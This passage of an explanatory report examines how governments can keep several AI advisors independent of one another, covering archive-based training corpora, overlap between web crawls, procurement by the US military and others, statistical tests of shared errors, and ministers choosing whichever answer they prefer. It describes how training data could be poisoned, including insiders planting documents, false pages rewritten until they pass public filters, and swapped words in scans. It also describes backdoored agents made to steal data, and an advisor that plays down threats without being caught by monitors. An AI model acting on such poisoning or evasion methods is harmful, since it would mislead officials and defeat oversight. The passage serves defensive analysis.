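A model built from national archives could be much more independent than Apertus. Its developers would know where each document came from and who had kept it since. An intelligence service would need an insider or a break-in to change a library's scans or a court's records. Langlais and colleagues kept the source address and licence of most documents in Common Corpus, so they could find and remove a source's documents if they learned it had been compromised. Known origins also help protect a model from legal challenges. Langlais and colleagues note that the Dutch model GEITje is no longer available because of complaints about its training corpus.

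Openness adds another protection. Hernández-Cano and colleagues published their data, code and intermediate versions of the model, so an investigator who suspects a planted claim about the border crossing can search the training text for it. Outsiders cannot do this with the leading commercial developers' models.

The main objection is that national archives are small. Kumaresan and colleagues planned for about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, a common estimate of the most efficient ratio, and trained on their curated sources up to four times. By the same rules, Switzerland's 6.8 billion tokens would be enough for a model with about 1.4 billion parameters, a fiftieth of the size of the larger Apertus. The first model Kumaresan's team built was about that size, and its best version gave usable replies to 8 of 100 test prompts, although a faulty tokeniser and other problems may have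 contributed. Their second model translates Tamil better than a larger Google model, but the team still lists factual knowledge as its main gap.

Archives also don't cover everything a ministry needs to ask about. Most of the Swiss collection consists of court decisions, and such a corpus would contain little about how a neighbouring government behaves. It would also be out of date. According to ti&m, the training text for the first version of Apertus ended in spring 2024. This protected the model from anything planted later, but the ministry would have to add retrieval to ask about this week's traffic, and false web pages could then reach the advisor.

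A published corpus is easy for an adversary to study. An adversary can download Apertus's filters, run them on a false page and rewrite the page until it passes. This is impossible with a commercial developer's secret filters. Official archives also contain text written by outsiders. The Swiss parliamentary records include petitions as well as debates, so a lobby group might get a claim into them without breaking any rules.

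Insiders pose a greater danger, because an archive protects only against people who cannot change it. Apertus's developers showed how little an insider would have to add when they planted harmless falsehoods in their own corpus to test whether such errors survive post-training. They wrote 50 documents for each of several false facts about Pokémon and later published all the documents. A dishonest employee could add a similar number without telling anyone.

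Changes to scanned documents would be especially hard to notice. Software that turns page images into text often replaces one real word with another, and Kumaresan and colleagues report that none of their filters could detect this. Someone working on the scans could deliberately swap a few words, and anyone who found the changes would probably blame the software. Cleaning the scans more aggressively can also remove good text. When the team read 41 passages that one of its filters had rejected, 37 were good Tamil.

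A national corpus also contains the state's preferred account of events. Suppose the ministry has believed for years that the neighbour's threats are a bluff, and has said so in all its reports and ministers' speeches. A model trained on them will probably repeat the belief, and officials may take this as independent confirmation. The neighbour could then surprise the ministry without planting anything, much as Egypt and Syria surprised Israel in 1973. A government could also shape its model's opinions deliberately. The Swiss team's method, in which a judge model scores answers against a written charter, would work just as well with a list of the ruling party's positions.

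These objections apply less to old newspapers, foreign court records and trade statistics, which are less likely than the ministry's own reports to repeat its current assumptions. A developer who wants an independent second opinion should give the most weight to material that neither the adversary nor the government wrote.

### Several corpora from one crawl

In a small language, training two models on different public corpora may not make them independent, because the corpora can contain much of the same text. This can happen even in Tamil, which has tens of millions of speakers. Kumaresan and colleagues collected an estimated 65.5 billion tokens of Tamil from books and from web corpora including FineWeb-2, CulturaX, OSCAR, HPLT and Sangraha. After they removed near-duplicates, 18.6 billion usable tokens remained, or about 15.9 billion after discounting sentences that also appeared elsewhere.

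Most of the web corpora came from the same few crawls. In CulturaX, 44% of the Tamil text was in groups of near-identical documents that also included pages from OSCAR. Two developers who each chose a different corpus would therefore have shared much of their training text, including any planted pages in the overlap. A search for exact copies would have missed most of this overlap, because removing only exact copies had left an estimated 45 billion tokens.

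Alrashed and Orabona found substantial overlap in larger languages too.

| Language | Tokens in all corpora combined | After removing near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 307 billion | 168 billion |
| Arabic | 301 billion | 178 billion |
| Hindi | 130 billion | 76 billion |
| Tamil | 66 billion | 19 billion |

The Tamil row is not strictly comparable with the others because its second figure leaves out translated text. The number of Tamil documents also fell by only 30%, so duplication may not explain the whole drop in text. The other three languages still lost more than two-fifths of their text.

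Corpora that specialists build for one language do not necessarily overlap less than general ones. Alrashed and Orabona included two such corpora, Sangraha for Hindi and VNGRS-Web for Turkish. Each kept only about 53% of its documents after deduplication, no more than most of the general corpora kept. The Arabic PDF collection mentioned earlier, by contrast, lost almost nothing. A national corpus adds independence when it draws on different sources, but filtering the usual crawl more carefully may add very little.

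Finding different sources takes a lot of work. For their first model, Kumaresan and colleagues converted 625,048 scanned pages from 4,438 files into text. When they first assembled the corpus, 98% of it still came from Common Crawl. Modern literary books supplied only about half a billion tokens, and classical and cultural works supplied 57 million. Scanned text made up about 2% of the tokens in the second model's main pretraining stage.

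Scarcity also leads developers to repeat training text. The second model needed about 29 billion tokens of Tamil, but the final corpus contained only 13.9 billion tokens of native text. The developers therefore trained on the web pages about 2.2 times and on curated sources up to four times, so a document planted in a curated source could be repeated up to four times. Souly and colleagues found that the number of planted documents matters more than their share of the corpus. If repetitions also count toward that number, which their main experiments did not test, an adversary would need to plant fewer documents in a small language than in English.

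### Pooling between allied states

Allied states could overcome some of these limits by combining their archives. Common Corpus, which contains text from many countries, gives an idea of the possible scale. It has about 2 trillion tokens, almost 300 times as many as the Swiss collection. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 100 billion parameters, although the leading developers now use far more text per parameter. Only nine languages have 10 billion tokens or more, so speakers of the others would depend on what the model learned from languages with more text.

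Countries can also find money and computing power more easily together. Apertus takes up a significant share of Switzerland's public computing resources, and its community lead told Ibrahim that not everybody agrees with this use. If pooling reduced a national model's error rate from 20% to 10%, it would bring the improvement shown in the last row of the earlier table. Some cooperation has begun. The Swiss AI Initiative held a meeting of open-source model builders on "global collaboration" in September 2026. SEA-LION's use of Apertus is also a form of pooling, which the Swiss licence allows without a treaty.

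A drawback of a common model is that a single successful attack could affect every government using it. With the 10% chance of success assumed earlier, an adversary who had to attack three allies' models separately would compromise all three 0.1% of the time, but would compromise a common model 10% of the time. Adversaries would also put more effort into attacking a common model than any of the three national ones. Officials comparing advice with their counterparts abroad might mistake the same model's answer for agreement between governments.

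States could reduce this risk by sharing computing centres, training code and tests, while each chose its own archives and had its own people write and score the post-training answers. The shared parts are expensive to duplicate and contain no claims about a border crossing, although an intruder could still tamper with them. Each state could also let its allies consult its finished model, which would give a ministry access to several models without paying for all of them. If the models' sources really differed, a forged document in one country's archive would affect only one of the answers.

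Allies also have their own interests. The neighbour that is about to close the crossing may belong to the alliance, with staff on the project and documents in the common archive. The ministry should therefore not rely on a pooled model as its only source of independent advice about the states that built it.

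## Choosing, testing and running a set of advisors in government

Most governments buy AI models rather than build them, and several now buy from more than one developer. In July 2025, the US Defense Department signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. In announcing them, the department's AI office emphasised faster adoption of AI and access to the companies' technology and talent (CDAO, 2025).

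The department had four contracts, but its technology chief, Emil Michael, later said that it had been "solely reliant on one model", Anthropic's Claude, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, the department designated the company a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove its products. Michael said in September that about 90% of classified work had moved to other models. In late October, Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, still doubted that the military had ended its reliance on Anthropic's technology.

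Litigation over the designation continues. A district judge ruled against it in August, but ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that an appeals court upheld it on 25 September. The judges split 2–1. In October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, which Morse (2026) considers likely in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*

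The War Department, as the administration calls it, has meanwhile added suppliers. In May 2026, it announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle for its classified networks. Some of these companies, such as Oracle, mainly sell computing services, so eight suppliers do not mean eight independent models. At the end of August, ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the department's portal for unclassified work (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

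Civilian agencies can still buy Claude. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates prices for the whole government, withdrew it in February and restored it after a court order in March, according to GSA (2026). The November price list in GSA's *Buy SI* ("super intelligence") includes products from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Perplexity and xAI.

### Why governments buy several models

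| Buyer | What it uses | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| US military, unclassified portal | Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok | Avoiding dependence on one vendor |
| US civilian agencies | Products from five AI companies | Low and stable prices |
| UK civil service toolkit, 2025 | Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Freedom to switch as tools improve |
| French civil service | One French chatbot | Protecting sensitive data |

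These reasons concern competitiveness and cost rather than resistance to manipulation. Michael worried that a sole supplier might fall behind its competitors. FedScoop reports that American officials credit GSA's purchasing strategy with saving over a billion dollars. Britain pays for models as it uses them, according to The Guardian's *UK government rollout of Humphrey AI tool raises fears* (2025), so it can replace one that stops being competitive. Its choice of replacements may narrow, because under a March 2026 directive, departments are supposed to favour British suppliers, as CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) notes.

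France, by contrast, is giving about a million state employees a single chatbot and bars them from using tools such as ChatGPT, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *France to spend €655m on AI and a single chatbot*.

The clearest American policy is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders defence and intelligence agencies to quickly bring in "the most advanced AI models from multiple vendors". It blames earlier governments for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* interprets the order as a way to stop any one company from becoming a choke point. The memorandum also requires agencies to test and secure their AI systems, which it defines to include data pipelines and labelling. Its public text does not propose comparing one model's answers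 with another's, though a classified annex may.

With these motives, governments end up with a menu of models from which an official picks one for a task, rather than a panel. Two officials who ask different models won't discover that the answers conflict unless they happen to talk. Michael said that the models "each have different attributes depending on the mission", but picking the right one for each question is difficult. Chen tested this with 15 models, the best of which answered 92.3% of a mixed set of questions correctly. Picking a correct model for every question that had one would have raised this to 96.7%. Chen tried four programs that chose a model after reading the question, and none reliably beat using the best model every time.

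Models on a panel can also share a weakness that the list of suppliers doesn't show. Toh and Mullins describe how the military runs models from several companies inside the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform that Palantir owns. The platform holds data from military sensors, data brokers and the open web, so every model that reads this data receives it through the same channel.

### Testing whether the advisors are independent

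The first step costs little. The ministry lists the channels that its advisors share. For the three advisors in the border example, the list might look like this:

| Possible shared channel | Where the ministry can ask | Advisors that share it |
|---|---|---|
| Web text used in pretraining | Developers and their published summaries | A and B, probably C |
| Labelling vendor | Developers, under a confidentiality agreement | A and B |
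| Teacher or judge model | Developers and their technical reports | C's model learned from A's |
| Search index | The companies that supply the advisors | A and B |
| Document store | The ministry's own records | None, since only C reads it |
| Hosting platform and its administrators | The ministry's own contracts | A, B and C |

The last row is easy to overlook because it has nothing to do with model training. If a developer refuses to answer, the ministry should assume the channel is shared. The ministry has the most leverage before it signs a contract, but GSA's buying advice does not suggest asking about any of this. It covers needs, pilots, data protection, officials to consult and costs.

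Next, the ministry needs a private set of past questions with known answers. Public benchmarks are unsuitable because developers may have trained on them and few of their questions resemble the ministry's. A model trained on last year's news can repeat from it whether the crossing closed, so the ministry should use outcomes that never became public or that came after the models' training ended, and give the advisors only documents from before the outcome. Somebody other than the suppliers should run the test. In the AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks*, a critic of the 2025 defence agreements argues that independent assessment of companies' claims has always been a core requirement for military systems.

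The marking also needs checking. Chen's first marking program misread wordy models' answers and got one model's accuracy wrong by 26 percentage points. An error like that would make two advisors look more different than they are.

Suppose the ministry asks 400 questions. A is wrong on 40, B is wrong on 48, and both are wrong on 16. Turning the earlier formula around gives the error correlation:

ρ = (0.04 − 0.10 × 0.12) / √(0.10 × 0.90 × 0.12 × 0.88) = 0.29

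The ministry can estimate how far chance could have moved this figure by drawing 400 questions at random from its own set, allowing repeats, recalculating ρ, and repeating this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results would run from about 0.15 to 0.43. B exposes nearly three-quarters of A's errors at the lower end of that range and less than half at the upper end. A test of this size can show that two advisors are not copies of each other, but it can't rank two candidates for the second advisor's place unless they differ greatly.

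The correlation ρ does not determine the all-wrong rate β, so β must be measured separately. If A, B and C are all wrong on 6 of the 400 questions, the estimate of β is 1.5%. Chen reports such rates with Clopper–Pearson intervals, which exclude a rate only if it would make the observed count, or a more extreme one, very unlikely. Here the 95% interval is 0.6% to 3.2%.

A test with no joint failures is easy to misread. If the true rate is β, the chance of seeing none in n questions is (1−β)^n. The upper limit of the interval is the rate at which that chance falls to 2.5%:

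| Questions with no joint failure | Joint failure rate the result still allows |
|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1% |
| 130 | 2.8% |
| 400 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% |

The second row fits a result described earlier, in which, on each of 130 science questions, at least one of Chen's 52 models was right. A ministry that got the same result in its own test and then asked 1,000 questions a week could still face 28 a week on which every advisor was wrong. These limits assume that the test questions are unrelated to each other and resemble future ones. Twenty questions about one crisis provide far less evidence than twenty unrelated questions.

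These tests measure honest mistakes. The ministry can test how the advisors behave under attack by putting a report containing a harmless invented fact into a sealed copy of its document store and counting how many advisors repeat it. Repeating the exercise with other facts and sources would show which channels carry a falsehood to several advisors at once, though it cannot reveal what is already in a model's training data. The White House memorandum calls for an "AI test range" for national security, which would suit these exercises.

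The ministry should repeat the tests after every model update, so it needs to know when updates happen. The memorandum requires agencies to make sure that no company can materially modify a system without the government's knowledge and approval, and the ministry could put the same condition in its contracts. It should then compare the old and new versions' answers to each question. If an update changes 15 answers, 12 of them from right to wrong, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 3.5% of the time.

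Running the questions is cheap. The usage fees for all of Chen's reported experiments, which covered 67 models, came to about $270. Writing good questions takes much longer than running them, and the ministry will have to replace them regularly because the suppliers see them in each test.

### Running the advisors day to day

Human analysts, like the models, should give their answers before they see those of other advisors. Kohli's comparison of human and model panels suggests that a human analyst can add a more independent view than another model can. This applies only if analysts form that view themselves. One American official told Vincent that staff may not bring in a product unless they have "run it through AI at least once". If all staff do this, their reports may share the models' mistakes. Analysts could instead file a short signed judgement first, then use AI to improve the report.

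If the ministry gives each advisor different sources, officials should expect more disagreement than if every advisor had all the sources. They should also record which sources each advisor had, or they may mistake the effect of a missing source for a sign of tampering.

Gradient Institute recommends adding checks that don't use a language model, such as fixed rules. A simple program could raise an alert whenever the number of lorries crossing falls below half its usual level, regardless of the advisors' answers. The institute also advises treating unanimity on ambiguous or new questions as a possible warning. If the advisors normally split on 30% of questions about the neighbour's politics, the chance that they agree on 20 unrelated ones in a row is about 1 in 1,250. Such a run could mean that the questions were unusually easy or that a false story has reached all the advisors.

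Officials will dismiss most alarms, and they will usually be right. The ministry should still log each dismissed alarm with the advisors' answers, who dismissed it and why, and the outcome once it is known. Suppose officials dismiss 200 alarms in a year and later learn the truth about 80. Their judgement looks sound if the dissenting advisor was right in 4 of those 80 cases. If it was right in 20, they are dismissing too many alarms, and someone should check whether those 20 cases concern the same country or official.

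### What several advisors cost

A supplier learns something about what worries the government from every question it is asked. A ministry that asks three companies about one border crossing gives an intelligence service three places to look for that question. Biddle (2026) sued for the release of the 2025 defence contracts and reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that all four contain an "information sharing" provision, which sets up a two-way exchange of data.

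France's use of a single chatbot reduces this exposure but leaves no other models' answers to compare. A ministry can instead run several companies' models on its own network, which keeps the questions from the developers but makes the network a channel that all the models share. This is probably the better choice for sensitive subjects, because a government can watch its own administrators more closely than the companies' staff.

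Each advisor also needs its own security approval, settings, accounts and logs. When GenAI.mil opened with Gemini in December 2025, officials said other models would follow soon, but ChatGPT and Grok took nearly nine months to arrive. Removing a model is slow too, as the months spent replacing Claude showed.

Security tools that work on one model may not work on another. Sanna (2025), in *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, collected 1,198 records of agents at work, using six models from five developers. In half of them, Sanna had made the agent steal data, either by planting malicious examples in its instructions or by tampering with its tools. Sanna then trained detectors to identify these records from signs such as odd timing or unusually large outputs. The detectors classified 92.7% of records correctly for the model they were trained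 on, but 49.2% for other models, about the same as guessing. Timing was the main problem, because the models run at different speeds.

Training a detector on all six models, with the model's identity as an input, restored accuracy to 90.6%. Monitoring several models is therefore manageable, but the ministry would need fresh examples of normal and tampered behaviour for every model it adds, and perhaps after major updates. Sanna's detectors also looked for known kinds of data theft. They might miss an advisor that plays down a neighbour's threats, because it may take the same steps, at the same speed, as an honest one.

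### Leaders who pick the answer they like

A minister with several advisors can often find one whose advice matches what the minister already thinks. If A predicts the crossing will stay open and C predicts it will close, a minister who has promised hauliers an open border can cite A and truthfully claim to have taken advice. The neighbour's intelligence service then needs to compromise only the advisor the minister wants to believe.

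Political scientists have long argued about the same problem with human advisers. Alexander George (1972), in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, proposed that presidents have advisers with competing views argue in front of them. He had studied how advice fails, such as when advisers settle their differences privately and present a unanimous recommendation, or when a president is impressed by a consensus without asking how the advisers reached it.

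George thought that advisers needed roughly equal competence, information and influence, as well as a variety of opinions. The president also had to take part, and there had to be time for debate. George wanted a "custodian", an official who would not push a policy of their own, to strengthen the weaker side and find someone to argue for options that nobody supported.

Richard Betts objected in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that multiple advocacy may only make the ambiguity of the evidence more obvious. Leaders rely more on what they already believe when evidence is ambiguous, so hearing several respectable opinions can leave them freer to follow their instincts. The debate also takes up much of senior officials' time, a drawback that George accepted.

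AI advisors make some of George's conditions easier to meet. They answer in minutes, have no department to defend, and can all receive the same documents if the ministry wants a fair contest. But they also strengthen Betts's objection. A minister can privately reword a question or switch models until he or she gets a welcome answer, while a president who ignored a human advisor had to do so in front of other people.

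An official acting as custodian could make it harder for a minister to pick whichever answer is most welcome. The custodian would put each important question to every advisor once, in agreed wording, and fix the rule for combining the answers before reading them. The minister would receive all the answers together, with each advisor's record on similar questions, and could overrule them only by giving a written reason. The custodian could later compare the minister's choices with what happened. If the minister had sided with the more welcome answer in 27 of 30 two-way disagreements, and that answer proved right in only 14 of the 27, choosing at random would have worked about as well in those cases.
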